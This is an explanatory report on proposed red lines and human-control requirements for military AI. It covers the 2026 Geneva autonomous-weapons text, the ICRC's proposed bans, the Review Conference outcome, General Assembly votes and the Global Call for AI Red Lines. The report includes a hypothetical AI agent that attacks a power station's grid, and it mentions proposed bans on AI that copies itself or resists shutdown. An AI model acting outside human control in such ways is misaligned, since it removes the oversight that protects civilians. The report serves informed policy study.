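# Red lines for human oversight of military and government AI: proposals and enforcement

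## Red lines, AI agents and the law of attack: the basic terms

Red lines for military and government AI are rules that forbid an act outright, whatever its benefit in a given case. Most proposals reserve a decision for people, such as whether to attack a person, cut off a city's electricity, launch a nuclear weapon or put a whole population under surveillance. Governments, humanitarian bodies, researchers and AI companies have drafted such rules. The rules cover systems ranging from missiles that pick their own targets to language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) that help staff officers write plans.

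Suppose an air force wants to disable an enemy radar that runs on electricity from a power station that also supplies a city. A planning officer gives the task to an AI agent, meaning an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human input. The agent uses satellite images and intercepted messages to trace the radar's power lines back to the station. Its next step depends on what the air force has connected it to. It might send the officer a recommendation to bomb the turbine hall, pass the coordinates to a drone that finds and strikes the building with no further order from anyone, or break into the station's control network and shut down the generators itself.

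Ordinary generative AI produces text, code, images or plans on request, while an agent can also act on what it proposes. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an essay from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, gives the example of a holiday in Italy, where a generative tool suggests when to go and an agent also books the flights and the hotel. The essay also describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft that is meant to give military planners AI-assisted planning and automated workflows. A military has therefore already ordered something close to the planning half of the power-station case.

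### The parts of a red line

"AI must never attack civilian infrastructure" is too vague to use as a rule without more detail. A usable rule for the power station might be that no soldier or contractor may let an AI agent attack it unless a named officer has approved that particular attack. The force would have to keep a record of the approval, and anyone who broke the rule would face prosecution. This rule has five parts.

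- It binds soldiers and contractors. The company that trained the model is outside it, and so is the model. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, legal obligations fall on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". A company can still train a model to refuse, but that is engineering and creates no legal duty for the model.
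- It forbids an attack without approval, which is much narrower than forbidding the attack. If the officer says yes, the city goes dark all the same. Only a ban on attacking power stations would protect the city from people as well as from software.
- It demands a specific human role, the approval of each attack. A weaker rule might ask only that somebody watch and be able to stop the system.
- It names its evidence, the approval record. But the air force holds that record, so an outsider has to take the air force's word for it.
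- It attaches a consequence to a breach, here the prosecution of an individual. A rule between states would need something else, such as compensation or sanctions.

The Geneva draft can be broken down in the same way. In the December 2025 version, almost all the evidence comes from each state's own legal reviews, tests and incident investigations. Exchanges of practice between states are voluntary.

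### Three kinds of system

The drone that finds and strikes the station without a further order is an autonomous weapon, a weapon system that identifies, selects and engages a target without intervention by a human operator. Under the draft of the GGE on LAWS, a system is still an autonomous weapon if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. The draft also covers systems that only damage objects, despite the word "lethal" in the group's title, so it would include a drone ordered to look for transformer yards in a certain district.

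The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, notes that armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), they generally do so where civilians are absent, and often with a person supervising.

A recommendation to bomb the turbine hall comes from a decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or plans to a person who formally decides. The best-known examples are Israeli. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes two of them using press reports: Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Analysts then vet the suggestions, and more senior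 intelligence officers choose the targets.

The agent inside the control network is harder to classify. It acts on its own, as an autonomous weapon does, but whether it is a weapon depends on what counts as an "attack", which states dispute. Buchan explains that a weapon is an instrument for conducting attacks, and the law of war defines attacks as acts of violence. He cites Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand as states that count the loss of a computer system's function as violence. On that view, code that stops the generators is a weapon. A state that requires physical damage could argue that shutting down a power station for a night without damaging it was not an attack.

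A rule written for one kind of system can miss the others. A ban on autonomous weapons does not cover a system that recommends targets, because a person gives the order, even if only after a few seconds' thought. A rule that a person must approve every target does cover that system, but it suits a cyber agent poorly, because an intrusion consists of many small steps, few of which look like choosing a target. A system can also change category without new hardware. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025 warns that some weapons could become autonomous through a software update or a change in military doctrine.

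In that submission, the ICRC tries to close one of the gaps. It would forbid armed forces to let a decision-support system feed target profiles directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. It would also keep such systems out of nuclear command and control altogether. On cyber operations, it only asked states to consider whether existing law is enough or further limits are needed.

### In, on and out of the loop

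The human role is usually described by its relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, chooses and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so a drone waits until an officer authorises the strike. With a human on the loop, the drone proceeds unless the officer, who is watching, stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the strike or is in a position to stop it.

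These labels are less precise than they sound, because they depend on what counts as one action. Suppose the officer approves the instruction "cut the radar's power supply". The officer is in the loop for the mission but may be out of the loop for everything the agent does afterward, including choosing the power station rather than a substation next to the radar.

The label also does not show whether the person has a meaningful part in the decision. Project Ploughshares asks whether control is meaningful when an operator approves a target picked by an opaque neural network for reasons the operator cannot grasp. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is stronger under the pressure of combat. An officer who does this is formally in the loop but serves as what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp". Diplomats have tried to improve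 on the label with formulas such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but they disagree about what those formulas require.

### The law of attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, limits what anyone may do to a power station, with or without AI. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty with more than 170 parties. They apply only in armed conflict. An agent that shuts down a foreign power station in peacetime raises different legal questions.

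The rule of distinction allows a warring party to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. The Protocol also forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, which matters for malicious code that might spread from one station to the rest of the grid.

Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality makes an attack illegal if the attacker should expect harm to civilians and civilian objects that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For the power station, the officer would have to weigh the value of disabling the radar against harms such as foreseeable deaths in a hospital without electricity.

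Precautions are duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The last duty can be met only if someone is still able to stop the attack.

An object is a military objective if it meets two conditions. It must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature. A civilian bus can become one by use while it carries soldiers, and stops being one when it returns to its ordinary route. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental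 Experts* (2026) uses the bus example to argue that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature.

The argument is persuasive for the power station. Software can learn to recognize a tank by its shape, but a power station's shape doesn't show whether it is supplying a radar this week. If it supplies both the radar and the city, it is a dual-use object, the most contested kind of target.

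Under the proportionality rule, a commander weighs expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, so the rule is not a red line. The ban on attacking civilians is one. So, as the ICRC points out, are the existing bans on indiscriminate, chemical and biological weapons, which apply whether or not the weapon contains AI. A new red line would leave less to the commander's judgment. Its supporters want this because a fixed rule is harder to argue away during a war. But a fixed rule will sometimes forbid a use of AI that would have spared civilians, and the ICRC itself accepts that well-designed decision-support systems may reduce civilian harm.

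The ICRC reads IHL as already requiring a human decision: people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and a machine's output may inform that judgement but not replace it. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), a paper for the UN's disarmament office, also places the duty to comply with the law on humans. On this view, humans are responsible for a strike on the power station, but it remains open whether the officer must judge each strike separately or may judge a whole class of strikes in advance.

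### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I adds a check before the fighting starts. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan notes that reviewers can approve an AI system with restrictions, such as confining it to defensive tasks or predictable surroundings, or requiring direct human control whenever it is in use.

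Whether a review would cover the agent that only makes recommendations depends on how "means" is defined. Buchan takes it to include equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Gospel and Lavender qualify on that reading, but software that only helps an aircraft navigate does not. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, conducts reviews as a matter of policy and only for weapons and weapon systems. Some armies might therefore have to review a planning agent that others would not.

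Software also changes after the review. Buchan would require another review only after a material change, such as when a program that defended a state's own networks gains the ability to pursue an intruder into the intruder's networks. Australia's defence department plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Language models are replaced every few months, and under Buchan's test it would be difficult to judge whether a new version is a material change.

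These reviews are weak evidence that a state is keeping to a red line, because the state examines its own weapon, usually in secret. Buchan quotes a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews at all. Others may conduct them secretly, but the Protocol has so many more members that secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Where states can make rules

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans lasers designed to blind. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objecting party can block a new protocol. The convention has no body to verify compliance.

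The parties set up the GGE in 2016 to work on autonomous weapons. Its recent mandate, reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group can agree on wording, as it did on 4 September 2026, but only the parties can open negotiations on a binding text. Their review conference that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

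Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, where all member states also sit, considers disarmament and international security first and sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly. The adopted resolutions do not bind governments, but the Assembly can also commission reports, start treaty talks and adopt a treaty text by vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after talks by consensus had failed. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it.

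The Assembly also has a wider subject, since its resolution 79/239 of December 2024 concerns AI in the military domain as a whole. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* includes decision support, cyber operations, surveillance and intelligence analysis in that field, as well as autonomous weapons. All three versions of the power-station attack fall within it, but only the drone version clearly falls within the CCW group's mandate. Project Ploughshares reports that some major states have resisted even preliminary talks in the Assembly. They argue that the proper place for such talks is the CCW, where any of them can block the outcome.

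The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in The Hague in 2023, bring together governments, companies and researchers. States can endorse a summit's closing document, but it does not legally bind them. Project Ploughshares values the summits for connecting technical experts with policymakers, but considers them less representative than the UN and less likely to produce an official agreement.

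## What the Geneva text and other proposals would prohibit

The GGE adopted its final report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch had chaired its 30 days of formal meetings since 2024. Delegations agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, a few prohibitions and a longer set of requirements for the weapons they did not prohibit. Diplomats call this structure the two-tier approach.

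The report is not binding, as several delegations stressed before accepting it. But diplomats drafting a treaty will probably start from its wording, so the changes made in the last few days could matter for years.

### The definition in paragraph 25

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, quotes and criticises the definition in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system has these features:

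- It is a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
- It can identify, select and engage a target.
- It can do this "in a way that results in loss of life".
- No "human being operating the system" has to intervene.

A few hours before adoption, the Chair stated for the record how the group understood this wording. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, the group did not adopt proposals to tie the definition to a system's purpose or main function. The definition depends only on what a system can do, so it covers an air-defence battery built to shoot down rockets if the battery can also pick out and shoot down a crewed aircraft on its own.

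Soldiers can sometimes take a weapon outside the definition by narrowing the choice of targets in advance. Under the Chair's explanation, this depends on who picks the individual targets. If planners have identified a particular tank formation, a weapon sent against it appears to fall outside the definition. If they have named only a category, such as any tank in a certain valley, and the system selects which objects to attack, the weapon falls inside. A commander who wanted to avoid the rules would therefore have a reason to describe a category as a formation.

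Two late wording changes matter most. The December 2025 draft referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, and a later version that Sari (2026) quotes in a working paper still had "functionally integrated technological components". The final text refers to components "operating together".

Sari thinks the old phrase was useful because it limited the weapon system to the parts the weapon needs to function. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the old definition excluded the station. The new phrase contains no such test. In a networked force, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is available may fire. The combination can change from strike to strike, so people cannot always tell beforehand which equipment belongs to the autonomous weapon.

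Sari adds that the definition rests on capability, so a sensor might meet it simply by being able to contribute to an attack. States might then have to conduct an Article 36 legal review of equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare. He objects that nobody can tell whether the group intended this breadth, though he does not call the breadth itself a flaw.

The Chair had defended the change on 31 August, some weeks before Sari's article. He said the new words meant the same as the old ones and avoided a term that delegations might understand differently. A state that wants the narrow reading can cite that statement later. But Sari's argument is stronger on the wording itself, because components can operate together without any of them being necessary to the others.

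The second change is that the final text makes loss of life part of the definition of an autonomous weapon. This looks like a retreat from the December 2025 draft, under which a system still counted if someone could use it without killing, for example to destroy an object or to injure.

The earlier clarification seems to have survived only in part. The Chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, and that delegations should read the opening of paragraph 25 together with sub-paragraph (b), which deals with effects. On that reading, a drone that can kill is still an autonomous weapon when its only target is an empty radar van. It is harder to classify a system that could never kill anyone directly as an autonomous weapon, which matters for attacks on power and water supplies. The same doubt applies to a weapon that can only injure.

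The definition may well change again. The Chair called it a working characterisation, and Turkey pointed out that sub-paragraph (c) leaves room for future understandings. The group had also dealt with late rewrites before. At its September 2025 session, delegations spent Thursday on the Chair's new version of the text's opening part and Friday on wording from the ICRC (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

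### What the agreed text prohibits

The July 2026 draft set out the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34. The ICRC singled out paragraph 32, which bans the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL".

Paragraph 32 would prohibit particular uses of a weapon rather than the weapon itself. It would rule out releasing a swarm of drones over a town for two days with orders to attack any vehicle that matches a certain profile, because nobody can foresee which vehicles will pass or who will be standing next to them. Using the same swarm against an armoured column in an empty desert for ten minutes might be acceptable.

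The paragraph seems to have survived the final session. The Chair did not include it when he listed his main changes on 3 September, and the next day Turkey still counted it among the paragraphs worded with "must".

Paragraph 32 adds little to the law. The ICRC itself describes it as a way of putting the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. In 2019 the GGE had already agreed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. Repeating the rule for autonomous weapons by name still has some value, because a military lawyer can ask an officer what effects they expected, and an officer who cannot answer will struggle to justify the attack. But the state that owns the weapons decides whether an answer is good enough.

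Turkey went further in limiting the text's effect. In its 4 September statement, it said that the "must" paragraphs reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only so far as that state is already bound. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it also refused to accept that the paragraphs reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states regardless of which treaties they have signed. Under this reading, the report adds no new prohibitions for Turkey.

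The old paragraph 34, which Austria's delegate described as covering "manufacturing and other issues", was deleted entirely. The Chair explained why on 3 September, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He found no alternative wording and left the matter to future negotiations.

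Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, with good reason. If the remaining bans cover only use, as the ICRC's description of paragraph 32 suggests, a state can build and stockpile a weapon that it may never lawfully fire, and it will be tempted to fire it in wartime. Armenia also regretted the lack of any rule on transferring these weapons or preventing their diversion. The new paragraph 34 follows the preamble of the CCW, which, as the Chair noted, every party has already accepted.

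The same revision softened a requirement that supports paragraph 32. The earlier draft would have required ensuring that people understand a system. The Chair said that this is difficult to ensure, so the new draft would require only that the system "can be understood". Providing a manual might meet the new requirement even if nobody read it.

The rest of the report deals with human judgement and control, legal reviews, testing and accountability. These paragraphs regulate weapons that stay legal.

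Austria later told the other parties that the result was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Switzerland called the draft of 3 September the minimum needed to continue. The campaigners took a similar view. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report understates the progress of the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

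### The two limits the ICRC wanted

In August 2026 the ICRC asked the group to add two rules that go beyond existing law. Both are much closer to what most people would call a red line.

The first would forbid states from developing or using autonomous weapons that target people, in any circumstances. It covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Convention. It also covers any weapon whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon searches for, such as the heat and outline of someone walking. A weapon that searches for tanks would remain legal, even though tanks have crews.

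The ICRC's main reason is that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a serious risk of unlawful killing. The risk applies to soldiers as well as civilians. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands gains protection from attack at that moment, and a wounded soldier may gain it by lying still. A machine that fails to detect this could kill people the law protects, and the ICRC mentions possible violations of the rule against denying quarter, which means refusing to take prisoners.

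It also predicts that the weapons will spread. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them.

This is a judgement about risk, and the ICRC's paper includes no test results or casualty figures to support it. The ban is probably hardest to justify for a fenced and mined border strip where no civilian ever goes. An autonomous gun there would endanger few bystanders, but it would still have to recognise a surrender.

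The ban may disadvantage armies less than it appears to. Armies want autonomy partly because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. But the Chair's explanation of paragraph 25 suggests that a drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot locked it onto a particular soldier before the link was lost, so the ban would not apply to it. The ban would still prohibit drones that search for soldiers on their own.

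The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The May and December 2025 versions of the Chair's draft contained this limit, but it was gone by July 2026. The ICRC wanted it restored because of cases such as a bus that has returned to its ordinary civilian route before the weapon strikes. Under the rule, a person would have to choose the target in any attack on a bridge or a house used as a command post. Armies therefore couldn't use autonomous weapons for many lawful attacks, though they could still carry out those attacks by other means.

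The ICRC's position paper (2026) says the matter is urgent because armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they target with them, while swarms and AI-assisted targeting are spreading.

Neither rule was among the main changes the Chair announced on 3 September. If a future treaty included them, Sari's worry about the definition would become more pressing. A broad definition places little burden on states as long as the bans attached to it repeat existing law, but once the treaty forbids something new, every state will want to know exactly which of its sensors and programs belong to a banned system.

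### The case against new bans

Russia gave its reasons in September at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It said that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for additional preventive bans or restrictions. It expected autonomous weapons to bring large advantages, including less of the harm that IHL is meant to limit. Russia accepted that people must control the weapons, but wanted each state to choose the form of control.

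Nobody at the talks disputes that IHL applies, but they disagree about whether general rules are specific enough to restrain anyone. If each state decides for itself what control means, other states have no common standard for calling something a breach. Austria made much the same point at that meeting when it warned against a multitude of national interpretations.

The United States has made the most detailed case that technologies related to autonomous weapons can reduce harm. In a 2018 working paper on their humanitarian benefits, it cited munitions that disarm themselves and systems that give commanders a better picture of where civilians are. It also argued that a robot can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Israel has similarly argued that existing law is adequate and that autonomy can make attacks more precise.

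The claimed benefits, including greater precision, are partly plausible, and the ICRC accepts that some AI tools may protect civilians. They are a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC does not propose that. They are a weaker argument against the ban on targeting people, because a more precise weapon can still fail to recognize a surrender. Several of the benefits also remain if a person approves the attack, since a system can show a commander where the civilians are and leave the decision to them.

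Turkey objected to a treaty of any kind, saying the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument or even a step towards one. It also wanted the record to show that the report does not require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. That reservation would make it harder for outsiders to check compliance with any future ban.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

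The GGE had asked the Review Conference to endorse its text and decide, again by consensus, how the work should continue. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026.

By August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text, including 66 of the 128 parties to the CCW. Jurist reported that the coalition counted 98 states halfway through the conference, but that figure included states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

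The United States preferred voluntary norms. It proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was enough. It also cited its 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

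The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gave the GGE a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group will draft the provisions first and then recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the failure to open formal negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia, while Jurist names the United States as well. Activists quoted in an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), accused both, though advocacy groups complained mostly about Russia. Under the consensus rule, a single objection was enough to block negotiations, so the public record doesn't show how firmly the United States would have held out alone.

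The new mandate modestly extends the old one, which required the group to produce "elements" of an instrument. The group can now write the instrument itself. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate was watered down.

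The critics have the stronger case on whether states will be bound, which matters most for a red line. The states that refused a treaty in November can refuse again in 2028, and no new prohibition applies in the meantime. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Activists say armed drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

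### Votes in the General Assembly

Opponents of a treaty are far weaker in the General Assembly. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. A year later it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York open to all UN members. In November 2025 the First Committee backed a further resolution by 156 votes to 5, and this time the United States and Israel voted against it alongside Russia.

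The resolutions that won these majorities asked for reports, consultations and progress in Geneva, and none of them contained a ban. A government that voted for more talks may still hesitate to give up a weapon. But the majorities are large enough that supporters could probably start treaty talks outside the CCW if they decided to stop waiting for consensus.

It is uncertain what states would gain by negotiating a ban on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. The Mine Ban Convention was negotiated that way after talks in the CCW had produced weaker rules, and China, Russia and the United States never joined it. Its defenders can argue that it influenced some states that stayed outside. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991, although it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the treaty, citing the threat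 from Russia. Members of a ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure to withdraw, probably sooner, because the states with the most advanced systems would be outside it from the beginning.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines covers AI much more generally than the Geneva text, which deals with one kind of weapon. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN on 22 September 2025, and the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organised it. It urges governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with strong enforcement.

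More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed at the launch. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Some employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals.

The call itself contains no list of forbidden acts. The organisers offer examples separately and leave the choice to governments. Several of them concern armies and states:

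- giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability
- using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour
- releasing, without control, AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

Other examples concern the models themselves, such as a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human authorisation, or that nobody can switch off. The organisers also suggest that a treaty would need checks that outsiders can audit and an independent body to oversee them, both of which the Geneva text lacks.

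Leaving out the list made it easier to collect signatures, but it postponed the harder task of agreeing on definitions. Diplomats in Geneva spent three years on a single category of weapon and still disagree about what "operating together" means. Nobody has done comparable work on "mass surveillance", and a government that tracks every phone in a city could sign a ban on it and still claim that its own program is targeted. The end of 2026 was never a realistic deadline for agreeing on such definitions, and governments had not done so by early December.

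Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He was speaking about global governance in general and did not single out the call.

The red line with the most agreement is human control over nuclear launch. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short statement includes no way to verify compliance. It also doesn't specify how much AI may do before that decision, such as warning of an attack or recommending a response. Agreement was probably easier because neither government wants to hand over the decision. Agreement on autonomous weapons is probably harder because several states expect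 an advantage from them.

### The proposals compared

| Proposer | Forbidden act | Exceptions | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE, report of September 2026 | Using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Weapons sent against a specific group of targets that people have picked appear to fall outside the definition | None of its own; Turkey reads the bans as existing law | Adopted by consensus; the group drafts an instrument in 2027 and 2028 |
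| ICRC | Developing or using autonomous weapons that target people | None | Proposed for a treaty | Not taken up in September 2026 |
| ICRC | Using autonomous weapons against anything that is not military by nature | Tanks, warships, military radars and similar objects | Proposed for a treaty | In the 2025 drafts, gone by July 2026 |
| ICRC, submission of April 2025 | Feeding target profiles from decision-support systems directly into weapons that attack people autonomously; using such systems in nuclear command and control | None stated | Recommendation to states | No agreement |
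| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Left to the negotiations | Left to the negotiations | Binding protocol to the CCW | No consensus in November 2026 |
| United States | No new ban | Not applicable | Non-binding agreement after five years | Replaced by a two-year mandate, legal form undecided |
| Russia | Nothing beyond existing IHL | Each state chooses its form of human control | Existing law only | Unchanged |
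| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Giving AI control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None stated | Political statement | No treaty |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Left to governments; examples include AI nuclear launch, killing without human control, mass surveillance and uncontrolled cyber agents | None stated | Public appeal | No agreement, with the deadline at the end of the month |

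## What "human control" would require

The prohibitions in the Geneva text leave most autonomous weapons legal. For those weapons, protection depends on what people must do before they launch one and while it operates. Diplomats have spent more than ten years trying to express that duty in a short phrase. The phrases sound similar but differ on whether a person must still be able to stop the weapon after launch.

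### The formulas in use

"Meaningful human control" is the oldest of these terms. The British campaign group Article 36 proposed it in 2013, and Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch still prefer it. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out an operator who just presses a button whenever a light comes on. It does not require anyone to steer the weapon. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, Stop Killer Robots told the GGE on 1 September 2026 that control need not be constant or direct, but that the level of control must always be sufficient, whatever measures an army uses to achieve it.

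*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, examines what would count as sufficient human control of lethal autonomous weapons. Its criteria are information about the system and an understanding of it, predictability, monitoring with a chance to intervene, interventions that work, and a person who bears responsibility. All of these are matters of degree. For example, an officer may understand a drone's search pattern but not why its software selects one truck over another.

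The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Judgment is a looser requirement than control, because a commander can judge that every vehicle on an airfield is military and later launch a weapon that nobody can recall. The United States has explained that the judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that it does not require manual control. This allows for weapons that armies have used for decades, such as homing missiles that nobody steers after launch. However, the Pentagon itself decides what level of judgment is appropriate for the weapons it wants.

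The Chair's 2025 drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. Sweden said that many states had already made a concession by accepting it in place of "meaningful human control", but the United States opposed it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, reports the American objections that the term was new, that IHL did not require it, and that states understood it differently. The United States also argued that combining judgment and control in one standard would leave even more room for different readings. It wanted the group to spell out the existing rules on attacks instead.

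Some supporters of strict rules distrust the word "context" for another reason. Sri Lanka warned in September that armies could cite the operational context to reduce human control during a war.

The fourth formula, "control and human judgment", replaced the others in the final negotiations.

| Formula | Main backers | Before the attack | During the attack | After the attack | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
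| Meaningful human control | Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch; Belgium and Sweden began from it | People understand the system, can predict its effects and limit its task | Someone can monitor it and intervene effectively | A person bears responsibility | Firing without approval of each shot, inside tight limits |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Designers leave room for judgment; commanders decide how and where to use the weapon | No fixed duty to watch or intervene | Nothing specific in the phrase itself | Weapons nobody can recall, if the military finds the level of judgment appropriate |
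| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Many of the states in the GGE in 2025; Cuba asked for it again in 2026 | Judgment and control, in an amount that depends on the situation | The same, so more in a town than in a desert | Left to separate rules on accountability | Little direct control where the surroundings are simple |
| Control and human judgment | Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; others accepted it as part of a package | People judge the expected effects and set limits | Control may be indirect, through limits set earlier | Left to separate rules on accountability | Automated controls that carry out an earlier human decision |

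### The dispute over one word

The draft report of July 2026 referred to "human judgment and control". The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, then suggested reversing the order. He told the group on 1 September that several delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". He offered the reversal as a package with a new sentence, which said that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the expected effects of the attack that it would comply with international humanitarian law.

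Israel welcomed the reversal. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, its delegate argued that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggested that people must control the system continuously while it operates. Israel wanted to be able to exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. The United States added that weapons had contained automated controls for decades, and that these carried out human judgments about what the law required. The United Kingdom argued more mildly that controls operated by people are only one part of what an armed force needs.

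A geofence, a software limit that keeps a drone inside a set area, shows what they meant. The geofence controls the drone even though nobody operates the drone during the flight. Pakistan replied that a person still draws the boundary, sets the time limit and chooses the target profile. If the text drops "human", someone may conclude that a machine can control itself.

Pakistan's point is persuasive, because the old wording never excluded a geofence. The July draft even added that the wording did not imply constant direct human control. But with the order reversed, a government could later claim that one program supervising another satisfies the "control" half of the phrase. Norway, which wanted to keep the old order, called the change a major concession.

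The phrase a state prefers doesn't reliably indicate how much restraint it wants. China, for example, asked for the old wording and called human control the core of the paragraph, but in the same statement it objected to limits on duration and area and wanted armies to be free to choose measures to suit the battle.

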